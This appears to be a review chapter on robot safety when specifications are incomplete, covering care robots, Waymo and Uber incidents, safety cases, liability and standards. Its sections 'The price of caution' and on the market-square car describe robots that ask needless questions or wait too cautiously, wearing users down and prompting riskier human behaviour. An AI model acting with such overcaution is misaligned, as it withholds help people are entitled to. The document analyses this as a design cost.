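The two tests affect each other. When the robot corrects a constraint, its planned fallback may no longer work, and if it makes the correction late, it may have no time to find another. Tsai and colleagues therefore want fast, simple software close to the motors to enforce the urgent protections without waiting for a slower model to interpret the scene. They also want the robot to keep a restriction in force until it has evidence that the restriction no longer applies, or until someone with the authority to do so lifts it. If the woman has told the robot to stay out of her bedroom, a guest's request for something from that room does not change the rule.

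This proposal has no experiments to support it yet. The researchers suggest trying it with water and a padded moving obstacle. Testers would vary the load, the floor's grip and the space available to find the point after which a safe stop is no longer possible, then check whether the robot acts before it. A delivery that ends with the bowl safely on a side table would count as a safety success, even though it delays lunch.

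### Enforcing rules while the robot works

A constraint only helps if the robot's task software follows it. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) put a separate program around a robot to enforce SLEEC rules like those for the ALMI care robot. Their example is a robot that helps patients with diabetes to exercise and keep to a diet. The program reads the robot's sensors, translates the readings into conditions such as "the user is not exercising", works out which response the rules require, and sends it to the robot. The response overrides the robot's planned actions once the robot reaches a stable state in which it can safely switch actions.

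In 750 simulated situations, the program always chose the response that the rules required. It took 76 milliseconds on average and never more than 104, which is fast enough for conversation and meals.

The tests compared the program with the rules, so they could not reveal a mistake in the rules themselves. One rule covers a patient who has stopped exercising:

- After one minute, show the next exercise,
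- unless she did fewer repetitions than expected, in which case encourage her,
- unless she has already had encouragement, in which case ask her on the screen how she is and what she would prefer,
- unless the exercises have caused a physical problem, in which case suspend the session and alert the nurse.

In the program's logic, each "unless" condition takes effect only if all the earlier ones are also true. A patient who finishes every repetition and then has knee pain will therefore see the next exercise a minute later. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot does not call a nurse whenever someone lacks motivation, and they leave severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary software. But a therapist who read the rule in plain English could easily expect the robot to call the nurse for this patient.

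The program also cannot detect missing rules. It defines the robot's behaviour as acceptable when no rule requires a response, *provided the set of rules is complete*. If a rule is missing, no rule requires a response either, so the program cannot tell the two cases apart. A general instruction such as "if no rule applies, stop" would not help, because no rule applies during most of the robot's normal operation. The fallback needs its own trigger, such as an unknown object, a sensor reading that conflicts with the others, or a hypothesis that the robot could not check.

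### The price of caution

Suppose the woman makes 100 requests and one of them is dangerous. A robot that questions the dangerous one and half of the others will ask her about 50 questions, only one of which matters. She will soon learn to say yes before the robot has finished speaking, even when the request is dangerous. Hospital staff respond to constant false alarms in much the same way. If she answers this way, KnowNo's guarantee fails too, since it relies on faithful answers.

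So the robot should ask only when the answer is worth the interruption, which is roughly when

probability of being wrong × harm if wrong > cost of asking

If fetching the wrong cup wastes a minute and asking a question takes ten seconds, the robot should ask only when the chance of a mistake is above one in six. When fetching a patient's heart tablets, it should ask the nurse even if the chance of a mistake is one in a thousand.

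With conformal prediction, the team can do this by setting a separate miss rate for each kind of task. A stricter rate needs more data, because the threshold for a miss rate of ε exists only if there are at least 1/ε − 1 past cases. That means 99 cases for a miss rate of 1% and 999 for 0.1%. Few teams will have 999 labelled decisions about one woman's tablets, so a fixed rule that always involves the nurse is more realistic for those decisions.

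The robot can also ask fewer questions by choosing actions that someone can undo. If it is unsure which cardigan she wants, it can bring both. If it does not know whether a letter is rubbish, it can leave the letter on the table.

The specification must also state what the robot does when nobody answers its question. The woman may be asleep, or the nurse may be with another patient. For each question, the team should write down how long the robot waits, whom it tries next and what it does in the meantime. If it is holding a bowl of soup, it might wait ten seconds and then put the bowl down. If it is holding a tablet that the nurse has not confirmed, it should keep the tablet out of reach and keep trying to contact someone, because a missed dose can also do harm.

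## Finding and repairing missing requirements after deployment

Some missing requirements become apparent only once a robot is working among people who took no part in its trials. Driverless cars have the best public record of such gaps, because American manufacturers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the reports. Several recent reports concern Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company.

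When a car breaks a rule, the rule may be missing from the specification, a domain assumption may be false, two rules may be in the wrong order, or the software may perceive badly or fail to carry out a correct rule. These faults need different repairs. For example, adding a rule about traffic cones will not help if the specification already covers them and the camera misses them.

In an early example, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, and each time it discarded the earlier positions it needed to predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crossing. The software detected the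 danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but then delayed braking for one second, as it was designed to do to prevent needless braking. The safety driver, who was supposed to intervene, was looking at a phone.

Uber's self-driving car was already required not to hit pedestrians, but its design relied on two false domain assumptions, that people cross at crossings and that the human supervisor watches the road.

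### Stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, and to stay stopped. Starting in September 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a bus but drove on before it had pulled in its stop arm, the hinged sign on its side. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this happened because the cars were also designed not to hold up priority vehicles, including buses. While a car was waiting, its software could classify it as blocking the bus and move it out of the way.

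Both rules were already in place when the problem began, after a software release in August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes inferred that a car was blocking the bus it had stopped for. The rule against holding up a priority vehicle lacked an exception, or defeater, for a school bus with its lights flashing.

Waymo found the first case through its own monitoring on 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October. Between 5 and 17 November, the company updated all 3,067 affected cars so that remaining stopped takes priority. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

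Violations continued, including one in Austin on 1 December (CBT News, *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*). The preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a different cause for another violation, on 12 January 2026. The car stopped for the bus and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

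A cautious robot should stop and ask, but the false assumption here was that the person would answer correctly. KnowNo's guarantee also depends on that assumption. The NTSB has not yet explained why the answer was wrong. The repair would be a better camera view if the picture was unclear, or more staff if the worker was under time pressure.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the November 2025 update had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that a query is not a finding that the update failed, and that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential. The update could have reduced the rate of incidents even though most came after it, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months. If there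 had been ten incidents in those two months and twenty in the next ten months, two thirds would have come after the update, although the monthly rate had fallen from five to two.

Some of the later incidents may also have had causes that the update was never meant to address. Waymo says in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that it has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if somebody sees and reports it.

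### Closed freeway lanes

In April 2026 six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had improved how it dealt with closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the defect to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. A car that recognises the cones but drives between them to avoid a lorry has its rules in the wrong order, while a car that does not recognise them has a perception problem. The "and/or" wording does not show how many of the cars had each fault.

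The June remedy addressed both faults. It also made cars slow down when they detect that they may be in roadworks, as a fallback for when they have already made the mistake. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

Eight more incidents in closed lanes occurred between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo narrowed the scope of its freeway driving on 6 November, but three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. It filed another recall, 26E086, on 19 November while still working on a remedy. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports Waymo's explanation that the cars enter closed lanes in "unusual circumstances".

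Even with that explanation, it is unclear whether the June repair failed or the autumn closures exposed new faults. Eleven incidents in under six weeks suggest that "closed lane" covers many arrangements of signs, cones and vehicles. If so, repairing one arrangement at a time will be slow, as in Koopman's scenario of many rare surprises.

The cause of Waymo's flood recall, filed in May, is easier to narrow down because perception had worked. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might detect a flooded lane and slow down but not stop. The specification may have asked only for slowing down, or the software may have carried out a correct rule badly.

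### Police who hold back traffic

The day after the three cars entered closed lanes, another Waymo car encountered a *traffic break*, in which police slow the traffic behind them to clear the road ahead. The car tried to pass the police and briefly drove onto the shoulder before they blocked it (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, the journalist Mack Hogan describes meeting a traffic break, in which a patrol car zigzags across every lane with its lights on, soon after moving to California. Hogan had never heard of the practice but slowed down and stayed behind the car anyway. People seem to follow a more general rule, such as "do not pass police who are holding traffic back", without having had to state it.

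Waymo may have lacked such a rule, or its software may have treated the patrol car as a slow vehicle to overtake. The June remedy may offer a clue, because it improved the response to emergency vehicles when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone. But police can also hold back traffic on a freeway with no roadworks. Nothing published confirms that this was the cause.

Recall 26E087 concerns a Waymo car's response to an officer directing traffic by hand. On 8 May 2026 the officer signalled the car to stop, and it did. Cross traffic then hid the officer. When the junction looked clear, the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo rolled out a software update between mid-September and 6 November.

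The car had clearly detected the signal and could obey it. Both AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* and TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* conclude that it did not retain the instruction once the officer was out of view. If they are right, the most likely gap is a missing requirement about how long a signal lasts. Few people would think to specify that a stop signal still applies when a passing lorry blocks the view of the officer. But the requirement may have existed and the software may have failed to keep track of the officer, which would be a fault of execution.

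### Why the cars can still have fewer crashes

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. This finding is compatible with all these gaps, because most of the incidents injured nobody and so were not counted.

Suppose driverless cars had 18 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 100. If driving into closed lanes caused two more, the cars would still have 80% fewer crashes than human drivers. The average mostly reflects ordinary driving, where a computer has the advantage of never being drunk or tired. It gives little information about what a car will do at an unfamiliar lane closure, and road workers bear much more of the risk of a car driving into one than the average pedestrian does.

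People also break these rules. In the January incident, five human drivers passed the same school bus. But human drivers' mistakes are fairly independent, while every car in a fleet runs much the same software, which helps explain how seven cars could enter closed lanes on one day. Shared software also makes repairs fast. Waymo updated its whole affected fleet for the school bus recall in under two weeks, faster than anyone could retrain 3,000 human drivers.

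### Pavements and living rooms

Outside the car industry, the public record consists mostly of anecdotes. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a graduate student in Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, wrote in CityLab about a delivery robot blocking the kerb ramp she needed to get off the road. The robot was waiting to cross, and she was stuck in the street when the lights changed. It had not hit anyone or moved dangerously, but it seems to have lacked a requirement to keep ramps clear. A wheelchair user could have supplied that requirement before deployment.

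One well-known gap in the requirements for home robots was pet waste. In 2016 a man in Arkansas described how his robot vacuum cleaner, while covering the floor as intended, had run over a puppy's mess during the night and spread it through the house. Its maker, iRobot, released a model in 2021 that recognises pet waste and cables. Hospital robots do not seem to have public filings comparable to NHTSA's, but that is not evidence that they have fewer gaps.

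### From an incident to a new rule

The home-care team can learn from the officer's case before a similar one happens with its own robot. Suppose the woman raises her hand to make the robot wait while she gets out of her chair. A visitor walks between them, and the robot loses sight of her hand and rolls into her slipper.

The team first has to learn that something went wrong. Waymo's incidents came to light through its own monitoring, police citations, cameras on buses and the news. Police and bus cameras don't watch a robot in a flat, and the woman may think the bump too trivial to mention. The team can give her a button to report problems, have the carer ask every week, and log each time somebody pushes the robot away. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the regulator NHTSA asked Waymo for video from at least 30 seconds before a possible violation until at least 30 seconds after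 it. It would be sensible for the robot to save the same length of video, provided the woman has agreed to it.

NHTSA's letter also makes a good incident form. It asks how the company learned of each incident, whether the car was inside its operating context, whether any system was degraded, when the car asked for remote help, and which software version it was running. With those facts, the team can replay the recording and look for the point where things went wrong:

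| What the replay shows | Likely gap | Where to start |
|---|---|---|
| The robot never detected the raised hand | Perception | Camera position or training data |
| It knew it had to wait but rolled on | Execution | Motion software or brakes |
| A rule to keep out of the visitor's way took over | Wrong priority | An exception or a ranking |
| It treated a hidden hand as a lowered hand | False domain assumption | How long a signal lasts |
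| No rule mentions hand signals | Missing requirement | The signals people actually use |

More than one row may apply. The team should leave the cause as "unknown" if the recording does not establish it, because a wrong label leads them to repair the wrong part.

The next step is to ask the other people involved, which for the cars means police, bus drivers and road crews. Useful questions for a police officer include how drivers can tell that the officer has finished and what happens when a colleague takes over. Asking whether a driver should stay put behind a passing lorry is less useful, because the answer is obviously yes. A road crew might explain that lorries knock cones over at night, so a gap in the row is not an entrance. In the flat, the woman may say that her raised hand means "wait until I tell you", while the carer knows that she usually forgets to tell anyone.

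A new rule could require the robot to stay where it is after a signal to wait until the person who gave the signal cancels it, but the rule also needs other ways to end the wait. Otherwise, the robot could stay in the hall all afternoon with her medicine because she has fallen asleep, and a car with the same rule might wait for an officer who has gone home. The robot could ask her after two minutes whether it may move, and a smoke alarm could override the wait.

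Each added rule can conflict with another, so the team runs the whole set through a checker again and replays old recordings with the new software. It also has to retest rules whose wording has not changed. The school bus defect appeared after a change to prediction, and engineers who retested only the rules they had edited would have had no reason to test behaviour around school buses.

Finally, the repair has to work in use, so the team needs to know how often the situation arises, not just how often the robot handles it wrongly. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Without that number, a lack of violations in July may only reflect school closures. Hidden hand signals are easy to stage, so the team can test the repair repeatedly. By the rule of three, 60 correct responses in a row would put the failure rate in these trials below 5% with 95% confidence.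 The team can then update the robots in a few flats before the rest.

Until the repair is ready, the team can narrow the operating context. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, and NHTSA's Tanya Topka followed up on the request in an email to the company. After the floods, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, according to a letter from NHTSA. Such limits work quickly and do not require a full understanding of the cause, but they help only if they exclude the right situations. Waymo had already narrowed its freeway driving before the three entries on 9 November.

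### Versions and approval

Abeywickrama and colleagues describe autonomous systems as long-lived and continuously evolving while they run. Their specifications therefore need version numbers, as software does. A version should tie together the requirements, the domain assumptions, the robot's rules, the operating context and the software release that engineers tested against them. For the raised hand, the entry might look like this:

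| Item | Version 3.2, replacing 3.1 |
|---|---|
| Reason | The robot moved when a visitor hid the woman's hand |
| Requirement | Unchanged: the robot waits when she asks it to |
| Assumption withdrawn | A hand that is out of sight has been lowered |
| New rule | Wait until she cancels; ask after two minutes; a smoke alarm overrides |
| Evidence | Rule check, replayed recordings, 60 staged signals |
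| Approval | The woman, her carer and the safety engineer |

NHTSA asked Waymo for a similar history, including the reason for each change, the versions before and after it, and whether the company had withdrawn the old one. Recall reports also have versions, so anyone judging a repair should check which one they are reading. The report that Waymo sent to NHTSA on 17 June briefly outlines software improvements and new procedures as the remedy for closed freeway lanes. The amended report of 2 July describes what the new software does and when the cars received it.

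Waymo's filings also show that it approved a software fix faster than a recall. Its Field Safety Committee decided on 30 October 2025 to release the school bus update outside the normal schedule. The Safety Board reviewed the problem on 2 December, two weeks after every car had the new software, and decided on a recall. If Waymo had waited for the board, the known defect would have stayed on the road for another month.

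A home-care team could let one on-call engineer restrict the robot immediately, but require a full review before anyone lifts the restriction or gives the robot more freedom. The engineer should still think before imposing a restriction, because a robot that may not enter the bathroom cannot check on a woman who has fallen there. The review should include whoever approved the original requirement. For example, a nurse has to approve a change to the medicine rules, while the woman mostly decides what her raised hand means.

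A robot's behaviour can change even when nobody edits the specification. If the supplier updates the vision model, the robot may recognise different things, so the team should treat the update as a new version and repeat the tests that depend on the model. A robot that has been switched off all winter may still be running an old version, so it should check for updates before it starts to move.

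## What can be claimed about trustworthiness when the specification is incomplete

Suppose software has checked every sequence of events that a model of the home-care robot allows, and in each one the robot calls for help in time if the woman it cares for falls. This result justifies a weaker claim than "the robot calls for help when she falls".

### What the proof covers

Calinescu and colleagues describe this kind of verification for the care robot ALMI. Engineers draw the design in RoboChart, a diagram language with an exact mathematical meaning. Software checks the diagram against the rules, and other tools can turn it into program code. For the home-care robot, the resulting claim might be: *whenever the software registers a person on the floor who agrees to a call or does not respond, it places a call within four minutes.* The claim is useful only under these conditions:

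| Condition | How the team can check it |
|---|---|
| The software registers a fall whenever there is one | Staged falls in every room, some behind a closed door |
| It correctly judges whether she agreed or responded | Recordings of mumbled and confused answers |
| The code keeps to the timing in the diagram | Tests while the robot's computer is busy |
| The battery and the telephone connection work | Continuous monitoring |
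| No other software can block the call | A review of every program that can use the telephone |

The proof does not establish any of these conditions. Even if the proof is sound, a robot that detects 95% of falls and connects 98% of its calls gets through after about 93% of falls.

*Safe-ROS* (2025) describes a nuclear inspection robot whose unverified controller was monitored by a formally verified safety component. The evaluation covered only one requirement, that the robot stop when it comes too close to an obstacle. A full safety argument would also have to define safe states, recovery and fault tolerance, since stopping is not always safe.

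*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes how verified components can fail to make a trustworthy system when their assumptions are incompatible, so adding more proofs may not help. For instance, the proof for a robot's arm may assume that the wheels are still, while the proof for the wheels assumes that the arm is folded. Neither proof applies when the robot holds out a cup while rolling towards someone.

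A check also applies only to the requirement as written. Tsai and colleagues give the example of a robot that must not spill a hot drink on a person or an animal, but whose programmed rule omits the dog. The robot's actions can pass every check and still scald the dog. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that, for software in general, only the people a system is for can decide what it should do in a case the specification omits.

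### A safety case for one robot

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to Burton and colleagues, the car industry's standard on malfunctions, ISO 26262, requires one. Older standards also contain tables that prescribe safety measures based on how critical a function is. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) explains that such tables are not enough for machines that adapt their behaviour to each situation, because the specified behaviour may itself be unsafe in a case nobody foresaw.

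For the home-care robot, a very short safety case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The robot is acceptably safe for bringing meals and medicine to one adult and for calling help after a fall |
| Context | Six named flats without stairs or pets; specification 3.2; someone with a key within 30 minutes' reach |
| Argument | The team searched for hazards in several ways, dealt with those it found, and gave the robot a fallback for situations its rules do not cover |
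| Evidence | Four separate hazard searches, rule checks, 300 staged falls without a missed call, 300 supervised tasks without a new type of situation |
| Residual doubt | Perhaps 10% of hazards are missing; up to one task in 100 may bring something new; real falls may be harder to detect than staged ones; nobody has tested the robot with a confused user |
| Monitoring | An engineer reads every report of a new situation, and a carer asks about problems each week |
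| Withdrawal | The claim lapses if the robot injures anyone, a pet moves in or the supplier replaces the vision model |

Each doubt should change another entry in the table. If the robot does 20 tasks a day in each of six flats, one new situation per 100 tasks means about one report a day, so an engineer needs time to read the reports. The doubt about confused users is harder to address, since a user can become confused after a fall. The team could alert the on-call carer whenever someone on the floor refuses help, or limit the claim to meals and medicine.

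*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) points out that developers can reduce the risk from an open environment but never eliminate it, so they have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable by society's standards and keep monitoring the system in use. An incomplete specification makes this harder because, as *Safe AI* (2022) warns, it leaves people unsure what the criteria for acceptable safety should be and whether the statements in a safety case reflect the safety actually achieved.

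In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had been in service for some thirty years, and the contractor had presented the work as finished while many hazards were still unresolved. An inspector can look for the same fault in a robot's safety case by checking whether any piece of evidence could have turned out unfavourable, and whether the team would then have changed its claim.

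### What an incomplete specification permits

People who agree that the specification will stay incomplete still disagree about what a team may do with it.

One view is that conditional guarantees are still the best available evidence. Kress-Gazit and colleagues argue that engineers who write a formal model have to state what they assume about the person, the robot and the surroundings. They can then see where the guarantee stops applying and design a robot that copes better when an assumption fails. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend combining methods, because a proof covers every sequence of events in a simplified world, while a test covers one sequence in a more realistic world. For example, two of ALMI's original rules clash when a smoke alarm goes off a minute after the user has fallen and refused help, and a test team might never have tried that sequence. The weakness of conditional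 guarantees is that people drop the conditions when they repeat them, so a brochure for the user's family may describe the robot only as "proven safe".

Others want developers to argue that a specification is sufficient rather than complete. Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's 1950 remark that nobody can produce rules for what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. They consider it difficult to determine when a set of rules is sufficient, and call for formal stopping criteria and ways to help stakeholders decide which values take priority. One objection is that the people who judge sufficiency often have a commercial interest in releasing the robot.

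A third group would judge a robot mainly by outcomes. In their view, it matters little whether the robot's rules are complete if it hurts fewer people than the alternative does. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a British consultation document, cites research on 25.3 million miles of driving by Waymo's cars, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. This is strong evidence that those cars are safer than human drivers on the roads studied.

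For a care robot, comparable evidence would be hard to get. Suppose human carers seriously scald someone once in 100,000 meals (an invented figure, since good records probably don't exist). By the rule of three, the robot would have to serve 300,000 meals without a scald to show that it is no worse, which would take 274 years in one flat at three meals a day. Outcomes are also known only after people have been exposed to the risk, and the average can be good even when one group is worse off.

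Finally, a team may decide not to build the robot. Calinescu and colleagues treat halting as a "valid and necessary outcome" when the people involved cannot agree on a stable combination of capabilities and rules. A project may also end because a necessary capability is infeasible or too expensive, or because removing the capabilities that caused trouble leaves the robot no longer useful. They call cancellation for such reasons a positive result. Cancelling also carries a risk, because a woman who falls and has no robot may lie on the floor all night. Sometimes the team can drop one capability instead. If nobody can agree when the robot may overrule her refusal of help, the robot can still bring lunch without that capability, and she can wear an ordinary alarm button.

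Arguing for sufficiency seems the most defensible approach, since the argument can draw on proofs now and on outcomes once they exist. But the argument is credible only if the team would have cancelled the project over some possible findings, because otherwise they would have written much the same safety case for a dangerous robot.

### The car in the market square

A robot can follow all its rules and still not be trustworthy. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a driverless car in a busy market square, where people cross the road without regard for the usual conventions. The safest option is to wait until the way ahead is completely clear, but on market day that may not happen until the stalls close. A human driver gets through by creeping forward until people make room.

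Creeping adds some risk, but engineers can limit it. At 3 km/h, with a response time of half a second and gentle braking at 3 m/s², the car stops within about 53 centimetres. Engineers could therefore let it move only when it has, say, a metre of clear road ahead. This rule does not settle whether a car may nudge its way through a crowd, or how long it should wait for a man with a walking stick who hasn't noticed it. Abeywickrama and colleagues point out that many of the social norms involved have no written standard, and suggest that someone may first have to compile one.

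Too much caution can also make other people behave less safely. One respondent told the Department for Transport that human drivers might become more aggressive around a car that drives too cautiously. In the flat, a robot that waits in the kitchen until the hall is empty will serve cold soup whenever the grandchildren visit. The woman may then fetch the soup herself, which is the risk the robot was meant to remove.

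### Trust after a failure

Experiments suggest that people often keep doing what a robot tells them after it has failed, even though they think less of it.

In 2015 Maha Salem and colleagues had 40 people visit a house where a companion robot behaved either correctly or erratically. Those who saw the faulty robot rated it less reliable and less trustworthy. Yet the faults had little effect on whether people complied with its odd requests, such as pouring orange juice into a pot plant. Compliance depended more on the request itself, including whether people could undo the result.

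Paul Robinette and colleagues (2016) tested whether people would follow a robot in a staged emergency. The robot first guided each participant to a meeting room, and it guided half of them badly. Then smoke filled the corridor and the alarm sounded. All 26 participants followed the robot, although they could have left the way they came in. In smaller follow-up trials, most people still did not leave the way they came in, even when the robot pointed them towards a dark room with no visible exit.

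In 2013 Munjal Desai and colleagues repeatedly asked people how much they trusted a robot while they were working with it. Trust fell after early failures, but questions asked only at the end of a session did not reveal the loss. The home-care team therefore has another reason not to rely on evening ratings.

These were short encounters with unfamiliar robots, and a woman who lives with one for a year may react differently. Kress-Gazit and colleagues expect a small gaffe to matter little, whereas dropping something the robot and a person are carrying together might affect the person for a long time. They also note that people become less careful with machines as they get used to them. So the team should not count on her to notice when the robot is wrong, even if it has been wrong before, and her continued use of the robot is not evidence that it is trustworthy.

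### Who answers for harm that no requirement covered

If the robot scalds the woman in a way nobody foresaw, somebody may deserve blame, and somebody may have to pay compensation. Burton and colleagues treat blame and compensation as separate problems.

The *responsibility gap* concerns blame. On a view that goes back to Aristotle, people deserve blame only if they had control over what happened and understood what they were doing. Engineers who could not have predicted the robot's behaviour may meet neither condition. But negligent ignorance is no excuse, so it matters how hard they looked for hazards, and they have a poor defence if the hazard worksheet shows that nobody talked to a carer.

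Burton and colleagues suggest narrowing this gap during design. A mixed team takes difficult cases from simulation, judges what the system should do in each, compares these judgements with its principles, and revises both until they are consistent. This gives the engineers more control over the decisions, but it does not cover what people do after the design is finished.

*What's my role?* (2024) reports an argument that a responsibility gap can be good because it spares people unfair blame. But people may blame whoever was nearest, whom lawyers call a *liability sink*. In the flat this would probably be the carer, who was in the next room and had no say in the design. The paper proposes writing down early who has which safety task, including the engineers. That also requires records. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes tracing each decision to the component that made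 it as essential for allocating responsibility after an incident.

The *liability gap* concerns compensation, and Burton and colleagues explain it with English law. Under *vicarious liability*, if a care agency's employee negligently spills boiling soup on the woman, the agency has to compensate her even if it did nothing wrong. If the agency's robot spills the soup, the robot is not a legal person, so it cannot commit a wrong for which the agency would be liable. She has to show that the agency itself was careless, perhaps in choosing or maintaining the robot.

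She could also sue the manufacturer. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 she would have to prove a defect, but not carelessness. The manufacturer can reply that the defect arose after the sale, or that nobody could have discovered it with the knowledge of the time. Software delivered over the internet probably does not count as a product under this Act. A new EU directive, however, treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

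Burton and colleagues propose that the law treat the robot as if it were a person only to make its user liable, as an employer would be. Otherwise an agency could reduce its liability by replacing a carer with a more dangerous robot. The proposal is easier to accept for an insured agency than for a daughter who buys a robot for her mother.

Under a 2018 Act in Britain, the insurer compensates the victim of a driverless car accident. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) also requires each authorised vehicle to have a designated company with general responsibility for keeping it safe and legal. Many practical questions remain open, and Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that secondary legislation and guidance will settle much of how insurers handle claims. Care robots have no equivalent scheme, but until one exists,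 a safety case can at least name the person who accepted each residual doubt.

### "Careful and competent" and "reasonably foreseeable"

Legislators cannot list every situation either, so they use general standards. Under the 2024 Act, a vehicle travels "safely" if it does so to "an acceptably safe standard", and "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic offence is acceptably low. A statement of safety principles must give these terms a more specific meaning and aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

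A standard like this covers cases that nobody has imagined. A court or regulator can decide that a careful driver would have waited without a rule about officers hidden behind lorries. But engineers may learn only after an accident what the standard required. In government workshops, members of the public found the phrase somewhat ambiguous and tended to explain it by describing behaviour rather than accident statistics. British driving examiners and vehicle approval officials have since developed a set of behaviours for assessing automated vehicles.

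The Department for Transport considers the standard higher than average driving, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. Some respondents wanted a higher standard for machines, while others feared that this would delay cars that could save lives. The National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* (2026) lists the draft statement's ten principles. They include responding safely to instructions from emergency services, which would cover a police traffic break even though they don't mention one.

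None of this is settled law yet. The relevant part of the Act was still not in force in June 2026. That autumn, the trade body techUK reported in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* that Parliament still had to approve the final statement.

According to Tsai and colleagues' summary, the international standard for care robots, ISO 13482, addresses hazards to people and, where relevant, to domestic animals and property under intended or *reasonably foreseeable* use. For example, an older person may lean on the robot to get out of a chair. The robot wasn't designed for that, but anyone who has watched an older person stand up could predict it. What counts as foreseeable also changes as methods improve. Once a vision-language model can identify a hazard from a photograph in seconds, a manufacturer will find it harder to argue that the hazard was unforeseeable.

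### The rules for robots in 2027

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and the recent delays to parts of the AI Act do not postpone it. European product rules like this one set broad safety requirements, which manufacturers usually show they meet by following detailed technical standards. The standards for humanoid and legged robots are late. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) summarises a guide that examined five relevant ISO documents and found that none had been published by September. One of them, a new edition of ISO 13482, was in its final approval stage.

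Another of the five, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial mobile robots that have to keep balancing. Cutting the power to such a robot is a dangerous fallback because the robot may fall on someone. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard and aim to publish it around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea. Manufacturers who sell walking robots in the EU before then will have to make more of the safety argument themselves.

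China has moved faster on humanoids, approving its first six national standards for them, which take effect on 1 April 2027. Sina Tech's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026) reports that five of them set technical requirements, including for perception and decision-making, and the sixth covers platforms for testing robots in simulation. The standards can make robots easier to compare, but a robot may perform well in a standard simulation and still be unsuitable for a particular flat.

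Research has similar gaps. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety, with less work on standards, cybersecurity and ethics. Buyers cannot wait for these gaps to close, but they can define where the robot will work, what it will do and whom it will meet before they talk to a manufacturer, since the same humanoid may fall under different standards in a factory and in a care home.
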